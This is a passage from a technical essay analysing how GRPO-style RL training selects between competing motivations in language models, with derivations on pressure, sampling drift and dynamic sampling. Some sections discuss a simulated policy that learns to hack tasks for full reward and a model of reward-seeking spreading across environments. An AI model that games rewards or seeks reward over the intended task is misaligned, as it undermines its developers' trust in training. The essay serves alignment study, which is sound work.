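| 0.005% and 0.015% | 0.0000234 | 0.000097 | 0.0025 |

In the last row, the square-root law overstates the push by a factor of 26. The contrast hardly changes from row to row. At 99.99% success, a group containing a failure is roughly as informative about A and B as it is at 99%, but such groups are a hundred times rarer.

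One function describes the whole difference between the two algorithms. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, define it in an equivalent form to

$$h_G(p)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma]}{p(1-p)},$$

and prove that it lies between 1 − 1/G and $\sqrt{G-1}$, reaching the upper limit at success rates of 0 and 1. GRPO's pressure is $\eta\,h_G(p)\,w(1-w)(e_B-e_A)$, so GRPO behaves on average like Dr. GRPO with a learning rate that depends on the prompt. For groups of sixteen, $h_G$ is 1.93 at a success rate of 50% and 3.73 at 99%. For groups of two or three it is constant, and then the two algorithms differ only by a fixed factor.

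This dependence on the prompt means that two motivations can earn the same average reward and still face expected pressure. Suppose A never fails on an easy prompt where B fails 2% of the time, and A fails 51% of the time on a hard prompt where B fails 49%. Both fail on 25.5% of attempts overall. If A and B have equal shares on both prompts, Dr. GRPO's pushes cancel. With groups of sixteen, GRPO's push is 0.0187η toward A on the easy prompt and 0.0097η toward B on the hard one, so A gains. Under GRPO, equal average reward implies zero pressure only if the rewards are also equal on each prompt. Otherwise training tends to favor the motivation that does better on prompts where the policy nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.

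An unreliable checker can increase the number of mixed groups while weakening the pressure between two motivations. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models a checker that rejects some correct solutions and accepts some wrong ones. The difference in average advantage between correct and wrong solutions is then proportional to the checker's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. The same factor multiplies the gap between two motivations. In the earlier example, with failure rates of 0.5% and 1.5%, a checker that wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers at random raises the measured failure rates to about 5.5% and 6.4%. With groups of sixteen, the share of mixed groups rises from 15% to 63%, but Dr. GRPO's push toward A falls by 5% and GRPO's by 19%. In most of the new mixed groups, the only failures are correct answers that the checker rejected, and these errors affect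 both motivations equally. A high share of mixed groups is therefore poor evidence that training is still selecting between motivations.

### When each response has its own parameter

In the calculations so far, training could change how often the policy picks A but not how well A or B performs. Real training adjusts responses as well as choices. An opposite extreme is a softmax policy over whole responses, in which each response $i$ has its own parameter $\theta_i$, called a logit, and

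$$\pi_i=\frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}} .$$

Raising $\theta_i$ increases $\pi_i$ and takes probability from all other responses in proportion to what they have. The gradient of the success rate with respect to $\theta_i$ works out as $\pi_i(R_i-p)$. A correct response's logit therefore rises at the rate $\pi_i(1-p)$, and a wrong one's falls at the rate $\pi_i p$. For two correct responses, the log-ratio is the difference between their logits, so in a small step of ordinary gradient ascent

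$$\Delta\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2}=\eta\,(\pi_1-\pi_2)(1-p).$$

Dr. GRPO multiplies the right-hand side by (G − 1)/G on average, and GRPO multiplies it by $h_G(p)$. Both responses always earn a reward of 1, but the more common one gains on the other. If they have probabilities of 60% and 30% and all other rollouts fail, the log-ratio rises by 0.03η. At 66% and 33%, with 1% of rollouts failing, it rises by 0.0033η. The more common response keeps gaining until saturation drives the factor 1 − p to zero.

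Common correct responses gain probability relative to rarer ones because they appear in more groups, so their logits receive more updates. A response that supplies twice as many of the successes receives twice the total update. An equal change in the logit of any correct response changes its log-probability relative to the others by the same amount, so the difference in total updates is enough to favor common responses even though the reward contains no preference for them.

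Motivations can gain from this too. Split the policy into four responses: a correct and a wrong one driven by A, and a correct and a wrong one driven by B. Let A and B have the same failure rate $e$. The log of A's share changes by the average change in its two logits, weighted by how often A produces each, minus the average change over all four. The log-odds of A against B then move by

$$\eta\,(2w-1)\,e(1-e)(1-2e).$$

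This pressure is zero only if the shares are equal, or if the failure rate is 0, ½ or 1. When A drives 75% of rollouts and both motivations fail 1% of the time, A's log-odds rise by 0.0049η even though the two motivations earn equal reward. That is about twice the pressure under Dr. GRPO in the earlier example, where A failed less often than B.

A difference in failure rates also matters less here. When A and B have equal shares and fail 0.5% and 1.5% of the time, Dr. GRPO raises A's log-odds by only 0.00019η, compared with 0.00234η for the single choice between A and B. Training mostly lowers the logit of B's wrong response, which makes B more reliable rather than rarer. This part of the pressure shrinks with the square of the failure rate, so it is a hundred times weaker when failure rates are ten times lower. Prevalence can easily outweigh it. If A drives only 25% of rollouts, its log-odds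 fall by 0.0055η per group, although B fails three times as often. At these failure rates, A's log-odds rise only if its share is above about 49%.

Neither policy is a realistic language model. A single response of several hundred tokens has a tiny probability, so if each response had its own logit, the term $\pi_1-\pi_2$ would be negligible. The effect can be large only where the probabilities of many responses rise and fall together. Rad and colleagues therefore group responses into "reasoning modes", such as standard ways of solving a problem, and give each mode one logit. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) similarly applies its analysis to clusters of solutions that share a strategy.

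The expected pressure depends on how responses are grouped. Suppose that near the ceiling A accounts for 60% of rollouts, through six correct responses with 10% each, and B for 40%, through a single correct response. Each of A's logits rises in proportion to 0.1 and B's in proportion to 0.4, so A's log-odds fall by about 0.3η(1 − p), even though A is the more common motivation. If the six responses shared one logit, A's log-odds would rise instead. In a network, the overlap between the six responses' gradients determines how far they act as one response or as six. A general disposition that produces many different-looking solutions might therefore become less common relative to a narrow habit that always produces the same one, depending on how the network represents them.

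### Neutral in one theorem, self-reinforcing in another

Two papers from 2026 disagree about how GRPO changes the relative probabilities of correct solutions. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar find that it preserves them on average, while Lochab and colleagues find that it concentrates probability on whichever correct solution is already most likely.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar describe training as a replicator flow, an equation from evolutionary biology in which each type grows at a rate equal to its fitness minus the population's average fitness. Here the types are responses, and a response's fitness is a score that depends on its reward. For GRPO, every correct response has the score $h_G(p)$ and every wrong one has zero. The average cancels when one compares two responses, so

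$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2}=\text{score}_1-\text{score}_2,$$

which is zero for two correct responses at every success rate. They call this state neutrally stable, since nothing on average pushes the proportions away from their current values or pulls them back after random drift. Their theorem also covers two other training methods. In STaR, which fine-tunes a model on its own correct solutions, their equations make the leading correct solution take over. In DPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, they make correct responses more equal.

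Lochab and colleagues start from a softmax policy and follow the ordinary gradient. A correct solution with probability $\pi_i$ appears on average $G\pi_i$ times in a group, and each appearance raises its logit by the learning rate times the advantage of a success, $A_+$. (They add up the contributions of a group instead of averaging them, which accounts for the extra factor of G.) They conclude that

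$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2}\right]=\eta\,G\,A_+\,(\pi_1-\pi_2),$$

which is positive whenever the first solution is commoner. As its lead grows, so does its expected gain.

The two papers disagree because they measure a step differently. Rad and colleagues write down both versions. Let $J$ be the matrix that converts a small change in the logits into a change in the probabilities, and let $A$ be the vector of average advantages. The gradient with respect to the logits is $JA$. An ordinary gradient step moves the logits along this gradient, and converting that change to probabilities multiplies it by $J$ again, so the probabilities change in proportion to $J^2A$. The natural gradient measures a step by the KL divergence between the old and new policies, which cancels one factor of $J$ and leaves $JA$, the replicator flow. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar analyze $JA$ and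 Lochab and colleagues analyze $J^2A$, so both results can be correct for the updates they describe.

Rad and colleagues label the $JA$ version "GRPO with KL regularization", which is easy to misread. The KL term in their derivation limits the distance between consecutive policies. The usual KL penalty in GRPO measures distance from a fixed reference policy, and adding it does not turn an ordinary gradient into a natural gradient.

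The natural gradient also gives the same result for both toy policies, the one that first chooses a motivation and the one that has a separate logit for each response. For failure rates of 0.5% and 1.5% and groups of sixteen, the expected changes in A's log-odds under Dr. GRPO's advantages are as follows.

| Policy and type of step | A drives 50% of rollouts | A drives 25% of rollouts |
|---|---|---|
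| Choice between A and B, ordinary gradient | +0.0023η | +0.0018η |
| Softmax over four responses, ordinary gradient | +0.0002η | −0.0055η |
| Either policy, natural gradient | +0.0094η | +0.0094η |

The learning rate has a different scale in the last row, so only the signs and the effect of A's share can be compared with the other rows. The push under the natural gradient is $\eta\frac{G-1}{G}(e_B-e_A)$, which does not contain the factor $w(1-w)$. It is zero when the failure rates are equal and favors A when A fails less often, however small A's share is. The push is still proportional to the absolute gap between the failure rates, so it vanishes if both rates approach zero.

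Language-model training typically uses AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient, so its updates are neither ordinary nor natural gradient steps. A network's parameters also affect many responses at once, which neither paper's theorem accounts for. The theorems therefore do not establish whether GRPO is neutral in practice, and experiments are needed to find out.

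### Whether self-reinforcement survives at the ceiling

Lochab and colleagues treat $A_+$ as a positive constant in their theorem, and from this they conclude that the divergence accelerates as the leading solution pulls further ahead. But GRPO's advantage for a success fades toward zero near the ceiling. Averaged over groups, a correct rollout has the advantage

$$\mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{success}]=(1-p)\,h_G(p),$$

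a formula that Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar derive. For groups of sixteen it is 0.97 at a success rate of 50%, 0.037 at 99% and 0.0039 at 99.9%. Putting it in place of the constant gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2}\right]=\eta\,G\,(1-p)\,h_G(p)\,(\pi_1-\pi_2).$$

The acceleration must end because $\pi_1-\pi_2$ can never exceed one, whereas $1-p$ can become arbitrarily small. Suppose the leading solution is ahead by 10 percentage points when the success rate is 90%, and by 90 points when it is 99.9%. Its lead has grown ninefold, but its expected gain per group is about eight times smaller. Lochab and colleagues' own first theorem implies the same thing. It shows that any policy with all its probability on correct outputs is a stationary point of the objective, whatever the proportions among them, which a constant positive advantage would contradict.

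Rad and colleagues keep the fading factor. Let $y_i$ be a correct mode's share of all the successes. In their large-group equations, which measure failure where this discussion measures success, the log-ratio of two correct modes grows at the rate

$$\eta\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,(y_1-y_2).$$

In groups of finite size, $\mathbb{E}[\sigma]$ replaces the square root, and near the ceiling the rate is proportional to the failure rate. Under their equations, a mode gains share only when its current share $y_i$ exceeds the sum of the squares of all the shares. If three correct modes have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, that sum is 0.38, so the first mode grows and the other two shrink even though they never fail.

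The ordinary gradient has the opposite effect among wrong modes. It reduces the probability of the most common kind of failure the most, which evens out the remaining failures. A nearly saturated policy may therefore fail in many different ways, with no single fault left for training to remove quickly.

Lochab and colleagues also argue that a correct solution cannot recover once its probability is well below 1/G, because most groups contain no example of it and so give it no direct update. Such a solution does receive fewer updates, but its relative loss, like the rest of the expected change, requires failures in the group. If a correct strategy still has 2% of the probability when the success rate reaches 99.9%, selection on reward therefore no longer restores it but barely reduces it further.

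### Which successful policy training approaches

When a prompt has several correct responses, infinitely many policies never fail on it, one for each way of dividing the probability among those responses. All of them earn the maximum reward, and the training procedure determines which one the policy approaches.

Under the exact natural gradient, the ratios between correct responses never change and the wrong responses gradually disappear. The limit is the starting policy restricted to its correct responses:

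$$\pi_\infty(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\sum_{y'\ \text{correct}}\pi_0(y')} .$$

Suppose a policy starts by giving one correct response 60% of the time and another 30% of the time, and fails otherwise. After training, it gives the first two-thirds of the time and the second one-third. If each response expresses one motivation, training preserves the starting model's 2:1 preference between them.

Hu, Ji and Telgarsky (2021), in *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies*, prove a related result for actor-critic methods, in which a second learned function, the critic, estimates the long-run value of each action. Each update adds these estimates, multiplied by a step size, to the policy's logits. This update is the natural policy gradient in the simplest setting, where each state has a separate entry. Training starts from zero weights, so all actions are equally likely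 at first, and the algorithm has no explicit reward for exploration.

Their point of comparison is the optimal policy with the highest entropy, which chooses uniformly among the best actions in each state. With $k$ actions and a discount factor γ, which sets how much future rewards count, they show that with high probability the KL divergence from this policy to the one in training never exceeds

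$$\ln k+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

over the whole run, given suitable step sizes and an environment in which linear functions describe the rewards and transitions. The policy therefore cannot give up any of the best actions altogether, since that would make the divergence infinite.

The authors describe this as a weak bias because it keeps the policy within a certain distance of the high-entropy policy but does not guarantee that the two will match. The distance can be large. With a single state, no future rewards and four actions, two of them optimal, the bound is 2.39, which would still permit a policy that picks one optimal action 99.7% of the time and the other 0.3%.

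The preference for high entropy also depends on where training starts. If all actions are equally likely at first, a policy that keeps its initial ratios ends with equal shares among the best actions. A language model starts reinforcement learning with strong preferences from pretraining, and keeping its initial ratios preserves them. The result of Hu, Ji and Telgarsky is therefore no reason to expect a saturated language model to divide its rollouts evenly between two equally good motivations.

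Under the ordinary gradient, Rad and colleagues find that the correct mode with the highest initial share eventually takes all the probability, because the pull toward it fades so slowly that its total over training grows without limit. The starting model matters here as well, but even a small initial lead grows until that mode has all the probability.

An entropy bonus changes the final shares of the two motivations. In Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's equations for GRPO, a bonus of weight ε makes the log-ratio of any two correct responses' probabilities shrink as $e^{-\varepsilon t}$, so the responses become equally likely. This continues after the policy saturates, because the bonus does not depend on differences in reward. The bonus therefore favors the motivation that can produce more distinct correct responses. If A can produce six and B only one, A's share approaches 86% regardless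 of where it started.

Lochab and colleagues aim for the same even spread, but only among correct solutions. They add a penalty for unevenness to the objective, whose single optimum then has no failures and gives every correct solution equal probability. In practice, they redistribute the advantage that GRPO gives to the successes in a group, giving more to solutions the policy rarely produces. The total stays the same as in GRPO. When all sixteen rollouts from a saturated policy succeed, that total is zero, so this correction disappears too.

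## Sampling noise, and how small pressures add up over a run

The pressures calculated above are averages over everything the policy might have sampled. A run samples only once, so the shares of A and B also change by chance, even if the two motivations fail equally often. Population geneticists have studied this kind of random change for about a century, and two of the 2026 papers on GRPO use their standard model of it.

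### Neutral drift

In the Wright–Fisher model, a population has N members of two types, and each new generation consists of N copies of randomly chosen members of the last one. If type A has a share $w$, its share in the next generation has mean $w$ and variance $w(1-w)/N$. Neither type has an advantage, but one eventually takes over, and the chance that it is A equals A's starting share.

Rad and colleagues apply this to GRPO. The algorithm averages over G rollouts instead of all possible ones. This adds noise with the same covariance as Wright–Fisher sampling and a typical size proportional to the learning rate and to $1/\sqrt G$. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar derive a similar equation with the batch size in place of N. In their theory, GRPO doesn't favor any correct solution over another, so nothing counteracts the noise, and they conclude that the policy drifts until only one or a few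 correct solutions remain.

Neither equation fits a saturated policy. Suppose half the rollouts come from A, half from B, and all succeed. Both equations then give ordinary Wright–Fisher noise, but GRPO makes no update. Rad and colleagues say that the rewards rescale the noise by a factor of order one, but near saturation that factor goes to zero.

The toy policy that picks A or B gives the size of the noise exactly. Let both motivations fail at the same rate, and take a mixed group whose rewards are already known. The rewards carry no information about which motivation drove which rollout, so each rollout is A's with probability $w$, independently of the others. Let $X_i$ be 1 if A drove rollout $i$ and 0 otherwise. The log-odds $z$ change by $\frac{\eta}{G}\sum_i A_iX_i$, which averages zero because the advantages sum to zero, and the variance is

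$$\operatorname{Var}(\Delta z)=\frac{\eta^2}{G^2}\,w(1-w)\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i^2=\frac{\eta^2\,w(1-w)}{G}.$$

The last step uses GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which makes the squared advantages in every mixed group add up to G. A group of sixteen with equal shares therefore moves the log-odds by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.125η, whether it contains one failure or eight. In Dr. GRPO, the variance has an extra factor of σ², so a group with one failure adds less noise than an evenly split one. A zero-variance group adds nothing under either algorithm.

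The average variance per sampled group is this amount times the fraction of groups that are mixed. Near the ceiling that fraction is about G(1 − p), so G cancels and the variance is about $\eta^2w(1-w)(1-p)$. The variance of the drift therefore falls in proportion to the failure rate, as the directed pressure does. If the shares w and 1 − w stay near one half, the random displacement of the log-odds over a thousand groups of sixteen has a standard deviation of 3.95η at a success rate of 50%, 1.52η at 99% and 0.50η at 99.9%.

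The comparison with genetics is closest under the natural gradient. A natural-gradient step divides the change in $z$ by $w(1-w)$, which makes the variance of A's share $\eta^2w(1-w)/G$ per mixed group, the Wright–Fisher value for a population of $N=G/\eta^2$. With η = 0.1 and G = 16, $N$ is 1,600, so sampling noise takes on the order of 1,600 mixed groups to change the shares substantially. At a success rate of 99.9%, the policy produces that many in about 100,000 groups. Under the ordinary gradient, the variance of the share is $\eta^2[w(1-w)]^3/G$ instead. For a motivation with a 1% share, that variance is about ten thousand times smaller, so sampling noise takes far longer to eliminate a rare motivation or to revive it.

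*Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (Fabbricatore and Palyulin, 2022) had already mapped a two-action natural policy gradient to an equation by the geneticist Motoo Kimura that combines selection, mutation and drift. Their version casts some doubt on the prediction of a permanent takeover, because it contains a term, as large as the noise, that pulls the two shares toward equality, as mutation between the types would. If the two actions earn the same average reward and the baseline equals that average, this term balances the noise, and A's share wanders over the whole range instead of ending at 0 or 1.

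In their equation, the noise comes from the variance of the rewards and from any difference between the average reward and the baseline. Both are zero when every rollout earns a reward equal to the baseline. With a fixed baseline below the maximum reward, such as the one used in Nie and colleagues' sign advantage, drift continues even at full saturation.

Selection in Fabbricatore and Palyulin's equation is proportional to the learning rate, while the variance of the noise is mainly proportional to its square. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps therefore gives the same total selection with about half the total noise variance. Geodesic's essay *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* reports simulations consistent with this. The simulated policy has three actions, two of which earn the same top reward and start out equally likely. Twenty runs from the same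 starting point ended with very different mixtures of the two, and the spread was narrower with larger batches and a lower learning rate.

Geodesic's policy is a softmax trained with the ordinary gradient, so an accidental lead also reinforces itself, at a rate proportional to the lead and to the failure rate. Early accidents therefore matter most, because most groups are still mixed then, which makes the noise largest, and the failure rate is still high enough to amplify any lead the noise creates. Once the policy saturates, the shares stay close to where these accidents left them.

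### Signal against noise

If A and B fail at different rates, training pushes the policy toward the one that fails less on average, with sampling noise around that push. In the earlier example, with groups of sixteen, equal shares, and failure rates of 0.5% for A and 1.5% for B, GRPO raises A's log-odds by an average of 0.0093η per sampled group. The standard deviation of that change is about 0.048η, five times as large. The total push grows in proportion to the number of groups, while the noise grows only in proportion to its square root, so the two are equal after about 26 groups. When both failure rates are ten times lower, this takes about 270 groups.

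In both cases, though, only about four of the groups needed are mixed, because failures don't become less informative as the policy saturates. How much a run can select between A and B therefore depends in practice on how many failures it produces, regardless of how many updates it makes.

Averaging over several prompts also reduces the noise. If the same two motivations compete on all 32 questions in one of R1-Zero's training steps, the average push per step is unchanged, but the standard deviation is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{32}$, or about 5.7.

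### How fast the failures run out

The total push over a run depends on how quickly the failure rate falls. In the simplest case the policy's only parameter is the log-odds of success. The gradient of the success rate with respect to that parameter is $p(1-p)$, and converting the step back into a change of probability multiplies it by $p(1-p)$ again. Near the ceiling the failure rate $f=1-p$ then obeys

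$$\frac{df}{dt}\approx-\eta f^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad f\approx\frac{1}{\eta t}.$$

When the failure rate halves, its rate of decline falls to a quarter.

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) prove in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* that this 1/t rate holds for softmax policies in general. If the policy starts with K equally likely responses, one of which is best, the gap between the best possible reward and the policy's average reward is at most $5K^2/t$. Once t is large, the gap is also at least $\Delta^2/(6t)$, where Δ is the reward difference between the best response and the runner-up. With 0/1 rewards, the gap is the failure rate and Δ is 1. For one right and one wrong response, the bounds are 20/t and about 0.17/t, so the failure rate falls as 1/t, though the constants in the two bounds differ by a factor of 120.

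The proof of the 1/t rate assumes that each update follows the exact gradient, and *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) lists the rate among its results for that setting. A run on sampled rollouts only has an estimate of the gradient. Language models also share parameters between prompts, so for them the rate is a benchmark rather than a prediction.

GRPO's rescaling of advantages makes less difference than it seems to. With a perfect checker and very large groups, Rad and colleagues find that failures fall as $4/(\eta^2t^2)$, much faster than 1/t. But GRPO's push between two motivations is then proportional to the square root of the failure rate, so the push still falls as 1/t. Once a group contains less than one failure on average, the failure rate also falls as 1/t, with a constant that depends on the group size.

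The natural gradient, by contrast, cancels one of the two $p(1-p)$ factors, so the failure rate falls by a constant fraction per step.

### What the pressures add up to

Suppose B always fails three times as often as A, and the overall failure rate at update t is 10%/t. With one group of sixteen per update and equal shares, Dr. GRPO pushes A's log-odds up by 0.0234η/t at update t. The sum of 1/t up to update T is about ln T + 0.58, so the total push has no upper limit. If the failure rate instead starts at 10% and falls by 5% of its current value at each update, the total push cannot exceed 0.0234η/0.05 = 0.469η.

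| Updates so far | Total push, failures falling as 1/t | Total push, failures falling 5% per update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023η | 0.023η |
| 100 | 0.122η | 0.466η |
| 10,000 | 0.229η | 0.469η |

The bounded total is larger for any run a developer could afford, because the logarithmic total overtakes it only after about 270 million updates. Whether the sum diverges depends on its behavior over infinite training, so knowing the answer does little to help predict how far a real run moves the shares.

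In the column for 1/t, the last 9,900 updates add slightly less than the first 100, again because of the number of failures. Over 10,000 updates the policy produces 160,000 rollouts and about 16 failures, half of them in the first 100 updates. The total push of 0.229η is about twice the standard deviation of the noise, 0.119η, so a few runs in a hundred would still end with A less common than at the start, even though B fails three times as often.

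The second half of that run contains about one failure, and the expected push over that half is 0.016η, against noise of 0.032η. So if the shares stay flat between updates 5,000 and 10,000, an observer cannot tell whether training exerts no pressure toward A or B, or exerts pressure that rarely takes effect. Distinguishing the two would require either many runs from the same starting point or a long stretch of training at a lower success rate.

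The behavior a policy shows at the end of a finite run may also not be the one training eventually favors. Mei and colleagues follow the exact gradient for three actions with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. When the starting probabilities are 5%, 1% and 94%, the policy is close to optimal after 100 updates. When the first two probabilities are swapped, it moves toward the second-best action and needs more than 7,000 updates to leave it. Geodesic gives a similar example relevant to safety, in which a policy can solve 80% of tasks faithfully or earn full reward every time by hacking them. If hacking is rare enough at first, the policy learns the faithful solution and appears to have settled on it, but with enough further updates it turns to hacking. In some runs, sampling noise makes this happen sooner, because a few early hacking rollouts can be enough for the policy to learn hacking directly.

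These reversals need a lasting difference in reward. Motivations that become equally reliable have no such difference, and how much of the early pressure survives in the final shares depends on the type of step. Under the exact natural gradient, the policy ends up as the starting policy restricted to its correct responses, so the total change in A's log-odds over an infinite run is

$$\ln\frac{1-e_A}{1-e_B},$$

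where $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the failure rates at the start. For 5% and 15% this is 0.11, which takes A from 50% of rollouts to 52.8%. B started out failing three times as often and keeps nearly half of the policy.

### A model of reward-seeking in many environments

So far the failure rates of A and B have followed a fixed schedule. *Physics of RL*, a LessWrong essay, treats them as skills that the policy learns while it shifts between motivations. One motivation is reward-seeking, which the essay loosely defines as habitually reasoning about wanting reward and then acting on it. The other is a set of local heuristics that work in one environment and may not carry over to others.

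Let $q$ be the share of reward-seeking rollouts in an environment, $a$ their average reward, and $b$ the average reward of all other rollouts. The essay calls $a$ the reward-seeking skill and $b$ the local skill. The policy's expected reward is $qa+(1-q)b$. Each of the three quantities is a logistic function of its own parameter, here $x$, $y$ and $v$. Gradient ascent on the expected reward then gives equations that match the essay's description of its dynamics:

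$$\frac{dx}{dt}=q(1-q)(a-b),\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=\alpha_a\,q\,a(1-a),\qquad \frac{dv}{dt}=\alpha_b\,(1-q)\,b(1-b).$$

The first equation is the familiar pressure between two motivations, with the gap in failure rates written as a gap in skill. The other two describe how each skill improves with practice, in proportion to the share of rollouts that use it and to a constant, $\alpha_a$ or $\alpha_b$, that the essay calls its learnability. Both skills can reach the maximum reward, so the gap between them can close, which ends the pressure on $q$.

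Reward-seeking starts out rare, so the policy mostly practices the local skill, which catches up while reward-seeking is still spreading slowly. In a single environment, reward-seeking comes to dominate if it starts with a large lead in skill and the local skill improves slowly, or if it starts without a lead but improves so fast that it soon gains one.

When the policy reasons about the grader more often in one environment, that reasoning becomes more common in others, and each local skill can transfer too. The essay treats these effects as additive. If reward-seeking transfers widely and local skills do not, each additional environment makes $q$ grow faster, while each local skill grows no faster than before.

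A simple case has an exact solution. Suppose reward-seeking always earns full reward ($a=1$), $\alpha_b$ is 1, and there are $n$ identical environments, between which the tendency to seek reward transfers perfectly and local skill not at all. Dividing the equation for $q$ by the one for $b$ removes time, and integrating gives

$$H(q)-H(q_0)=n\,[H(b)-H(b_0)],\qquad H(u)=\ln\frac{u}{1-u}-\frac1u .$$

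If reward-seeking starts at 1% of rollouts and the local skill at 50%, then by the time the local skill reaches 99.9%, reward-seeking has grown to 1.1% with one environment, 4.5% with ten, 13% with twelve and 52% with thirteen. Below the threshold of 13 environments, the local skill saturates first and reward-seeking almost stops growing. If reward-seeking starts at 0.1%, the threshold rises to about 127 environments.

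In this example, the reward-seeking share never completely stops growing. As the local skill approaches 100%, $H(b)$ grows like the logarithm of one over the skill's failure rate, so each tenfold drop in the failure rate adds the same amount to $H(q)$. Like the earlier logarithmic sum, this growth has no upper bound but hardly matters over a finite run. With one environment and a local skill of 99.99%, reward-seeking has reached only 1.11%.

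The essay reports the same kind of scaling law. The smaller the initial share of reward-seeking, the more environments it takes for reward-seeking to dominate, and the boundary is roughly a straight line on log-log axes. That law depends on the type of step. Under the natural gradient, a small initial share matters much less. In the example above, about seven environments are enough for a start of 1% and ten for a start of 0.1%, because the number needed grows only logarithmically as the starting odds shrink. More environments still favor reward-seeking, but the boundary is no longer straight on those axes.

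The essay's simulations also cover environments that are not identical. They place each environment at a point in an abstract space and let transfer weaken with distance. The points come from a four-dimensional normal distribution, a long-tailed one, or a normal distribution in 100 dimensions. Starting shares, starting skills and learnabilities vary randomly between environments. The simulations integrate the equations for between 1 and 10,000 environments to find the smallest number at which the trained policy's average share of reward-seeking exceeds a threshold. The median of this number over many random draws rises as the initial share falls, with similar slopes for all three arrangements. The author rescaled the distances in each arrangement to make the thresholds comparable, so only the slopes are informative.

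These results assume that reward-seeking is more successful on average at the start and transfers at least as well as local skill, and they are not evidence that either assumption holds for language models. The author calls several features of the model unrealistic: every rollout either seeks reward or does not, a single number describes the tendency to do so, transfers add linearly, and practice in the local skill never helps a reward-seeking rollout. This last feature works against reward-seeking, since a language model that has learned to program can presumably use that ability for any motive. The equations also leave out sampling noise, which could decide the outcome when only one rollout in a thousand seeks reward. The author proposes testing the equations on small language models, where researchers can set the skill gap and measure the transfer, before analyzing them further.

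A commenter on the essay objects that its model ignores the effort of reasoning and of learning a skill. If one general skill can replace many local ones, having fewer skills to learn might be enough to favor reward-seeking, even if it is rare at first. But if reward-seeking still relies on the local skill in each environment, thinking about reward is extra work, and the policy would do better to improve the local skill further. The essay mentions the issue only in a footnote, which sets aside penalties on reasoning length.

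Near saturation, such a penalty could decide the result, just as a slight length penalty can when every rollout succeeds. If training penalizes reward-seeking rollouts by an average of $c$ for their extra reasoning, $a-b$ in the first equation becomes $a-b-c$. A penalty of one percentage point of reward then outweighs any skill gap smaller than one point.

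## What dynamic sampling changes in the calculation

The pressures calculated so far are averages over all sampled groups. With groups of sixteen and a success rate of 99.9%, about 62 of every 63 groups produce no update. Dynamic sampling replaces these groups until every group in the batch contains both successes and failures.

### The procedure

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, introduced dynamic sampling as one of four changes to GRPO. One training step works as follows:

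1. Draw a batch of prompts from the training set.
2. Sample G responses to each prompt from the current policy and check the answers.
3. Discard every group whose answers are all correct or all wrong, and put the remaining groups in a buffer.
4. If the buffer is not yet full, draw more prompts and repeat, leaving the policy unchanged.
5. When the buffer is full, compute the advantages and update the policy.

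Yu and colleagues use batches of 512 prompts with 16 responses each and take 16 gradient steps on each full batch. As before, the results are exact only for the first step on each batch.

The filter in step 3 checks only whether answers are correct, although DAPO's full reward also penalizes very long responses. It therefore discards a group of sixteen correct answers even if one is too long, so the length penalty has no effect. In the DAPO implementation documented in nano-verl's *Recipe*, the filter criterion is a setting that can be accuracy or a reward score. If the filter uses a score that includes the length penalty, the same group stays in the batch and the penalty takes effect.

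When mixed groups are rare, the loop can run for a very long time, so implementations limit it. Swift's *DAPO* has a maximum number of resampling attempts. With the example settings in NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL*, the loop draws 1,536 prompts at a time to fill a batch of 512, discards surplus mixed groups, and stops with an error if ten draws are not enough. nano-verl gives the same numbers but lets developers switch the limit off. Ten draws yield 15,360 groups, so on average at least one group in 30 must be mixed to fill the batch. If the policy is equally good at every prompt, a run with groups of sixteen reaches this limit at a success rate of about 99.8%.

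### One factor rescales the average update

The effect of the filter on the average update takes one line of probability (again an elementary calculation, not a published result). Let $M$ be the fraction of sampled groups that are mixed, averaged over the prompts in the training set:

$$M=\mathbb{E}_q\big[1-p_q^{\,G}-(1-p_q)^G\big].$$

A zero-variance group contributes $g=0$, so $\mathbb{E}[g]=M\,\mathbb{E}[g\mid\text{mixed}]$, and therefore

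$$\mathbb{E}[g\mid\text{mixed}]=\frac{\mathbb{E}[g]}{M}.$$

Filtering makes the average update longer by a factor of 1/M and leaves its direction unchanged. It multiplies the selection pressure between two motivations by the same factor. (DAPO weights all tokens in a batch equally, so groups with long responses count for more, and the factor is then only approximate.)

Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict this in *Learning from Hard Prompts*. They prove that filtering multiplies the average advantage of a correct response by $1/(1-p^{G-1})$ and that of a wrong response by $1/(1-(1-p)^{G-1})$. When the success rate $p$ is 99% and the group size $G$ is 16, these factors are 7.1 and 1.0. On hard prompts, the factor is larger for wrong responses, and Gan and colleagues conclude that the model there learns to avoid wrong answers instead of using the rare correct ones.

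Their theorem is correct, but it describes the average advantage per response, and filtering also changes the proportions of correct and wrong responses. At a success rate of 99%, the share of wrong responses rises from 1% to 6.7%, and the share of correct ones falls from 99% to 93.3%. Each share multiplied by its average advantage grows by a factor of 1/M, or 6.7, for both kinds, so the balance between successes and failures stays the same. The remedy Gan and colleagues propose does change the balance by doubling the advantage of correct responses in groups where fewer than half succeed, but a nearly solved prompt almost never produces such a group.

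If all prompts saturate together, $M$ shrinks along with the pressure. Once almost every mixed group contains exactly one failure, $M$ is about G(1 − p), and for the policy that simply chooses between A and B, GRPO's pressure per retained group is

$$S_{\text{filtered}}\approx\eta\,\frac{\sqrt{G-1}}{G}\;w(1-w)\,\frac{e_B-e_A}{1-p}.$$

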